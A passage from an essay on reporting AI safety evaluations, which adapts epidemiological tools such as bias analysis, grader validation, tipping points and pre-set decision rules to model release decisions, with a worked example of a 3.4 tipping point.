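Naming hidden features is the most useful entry, because evaluators can measure a feature once someone has named it, ideally before the test. In a related recommendation, ICH advises medical researchers choosing between several definitions of a disease to use bias analysis to compare the likely errors while they are still designing the study. Safety evaluators could work out which features would do the most damage before they write the prompts, and record those features. Adding a yes-or-no label to 10,000 prompts takes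 much less work before the test than reconstructing it later.

The report should also describe how evaluators checked the grader. ICH warns researchers who reuse an earlier validation to consider how the new population differs. A grader that catches nearly every unsafe answer to a short question may miss many in a forty-message conversation, and long conversations make up 90% of use in this example. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the true margin is about 1.7 instead of 3.4.

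Developers test for many kinds of harm and should report a tipping point for each, as the Global Flourishing Study does for its associations. If a release depends on passing every test, the smallest tipping point determines how fragile the decision is. If a company ran 20 evaluations and published tipping points only for the ten most robust results, readers could not tell how fragile its decision was.

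The decision rule is there because Petersen, Xu and their colleagues found that researchers who calculate a worrying number and have made no plan for it tend to carry on as before. Mukundan and colleagues propose something similar in their "Validity Case", a document that links a claim about an AI system to its evidence and specifies what happens if the evidence fails. The options include permitting a narrower use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim and reconsidering decisions that relied on it. In the running example, a tipping point of 3.4 would trigger the limited release. The company could then sample live traffic from its existing customers and recalculate before going further.

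Publishing a list of features that make a model fail could help attackers, so a company might publish the tipping point and the number of named features but give the names only to an outside reviewer. The reviewer would need enough access to check that the list is complete and that the company did not choose the comparison to make the result look better.

Evaluators can fill in a fixed reporting format as mechanically as some epidemiologists calculate E-values, and a complete report may still name the wrong features. The *TARGET Statement*, a 21-item checklist for medical studies that imitate a randomised trial, went through a survey of experts in six countries, a three-day drafting meeting and a pilot with 108 prospective users before its wording was settled. AI evaluators could similarly test a format like this one by giving reviewers reports on models already in use and checking whether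 they can identify the models that later failed.
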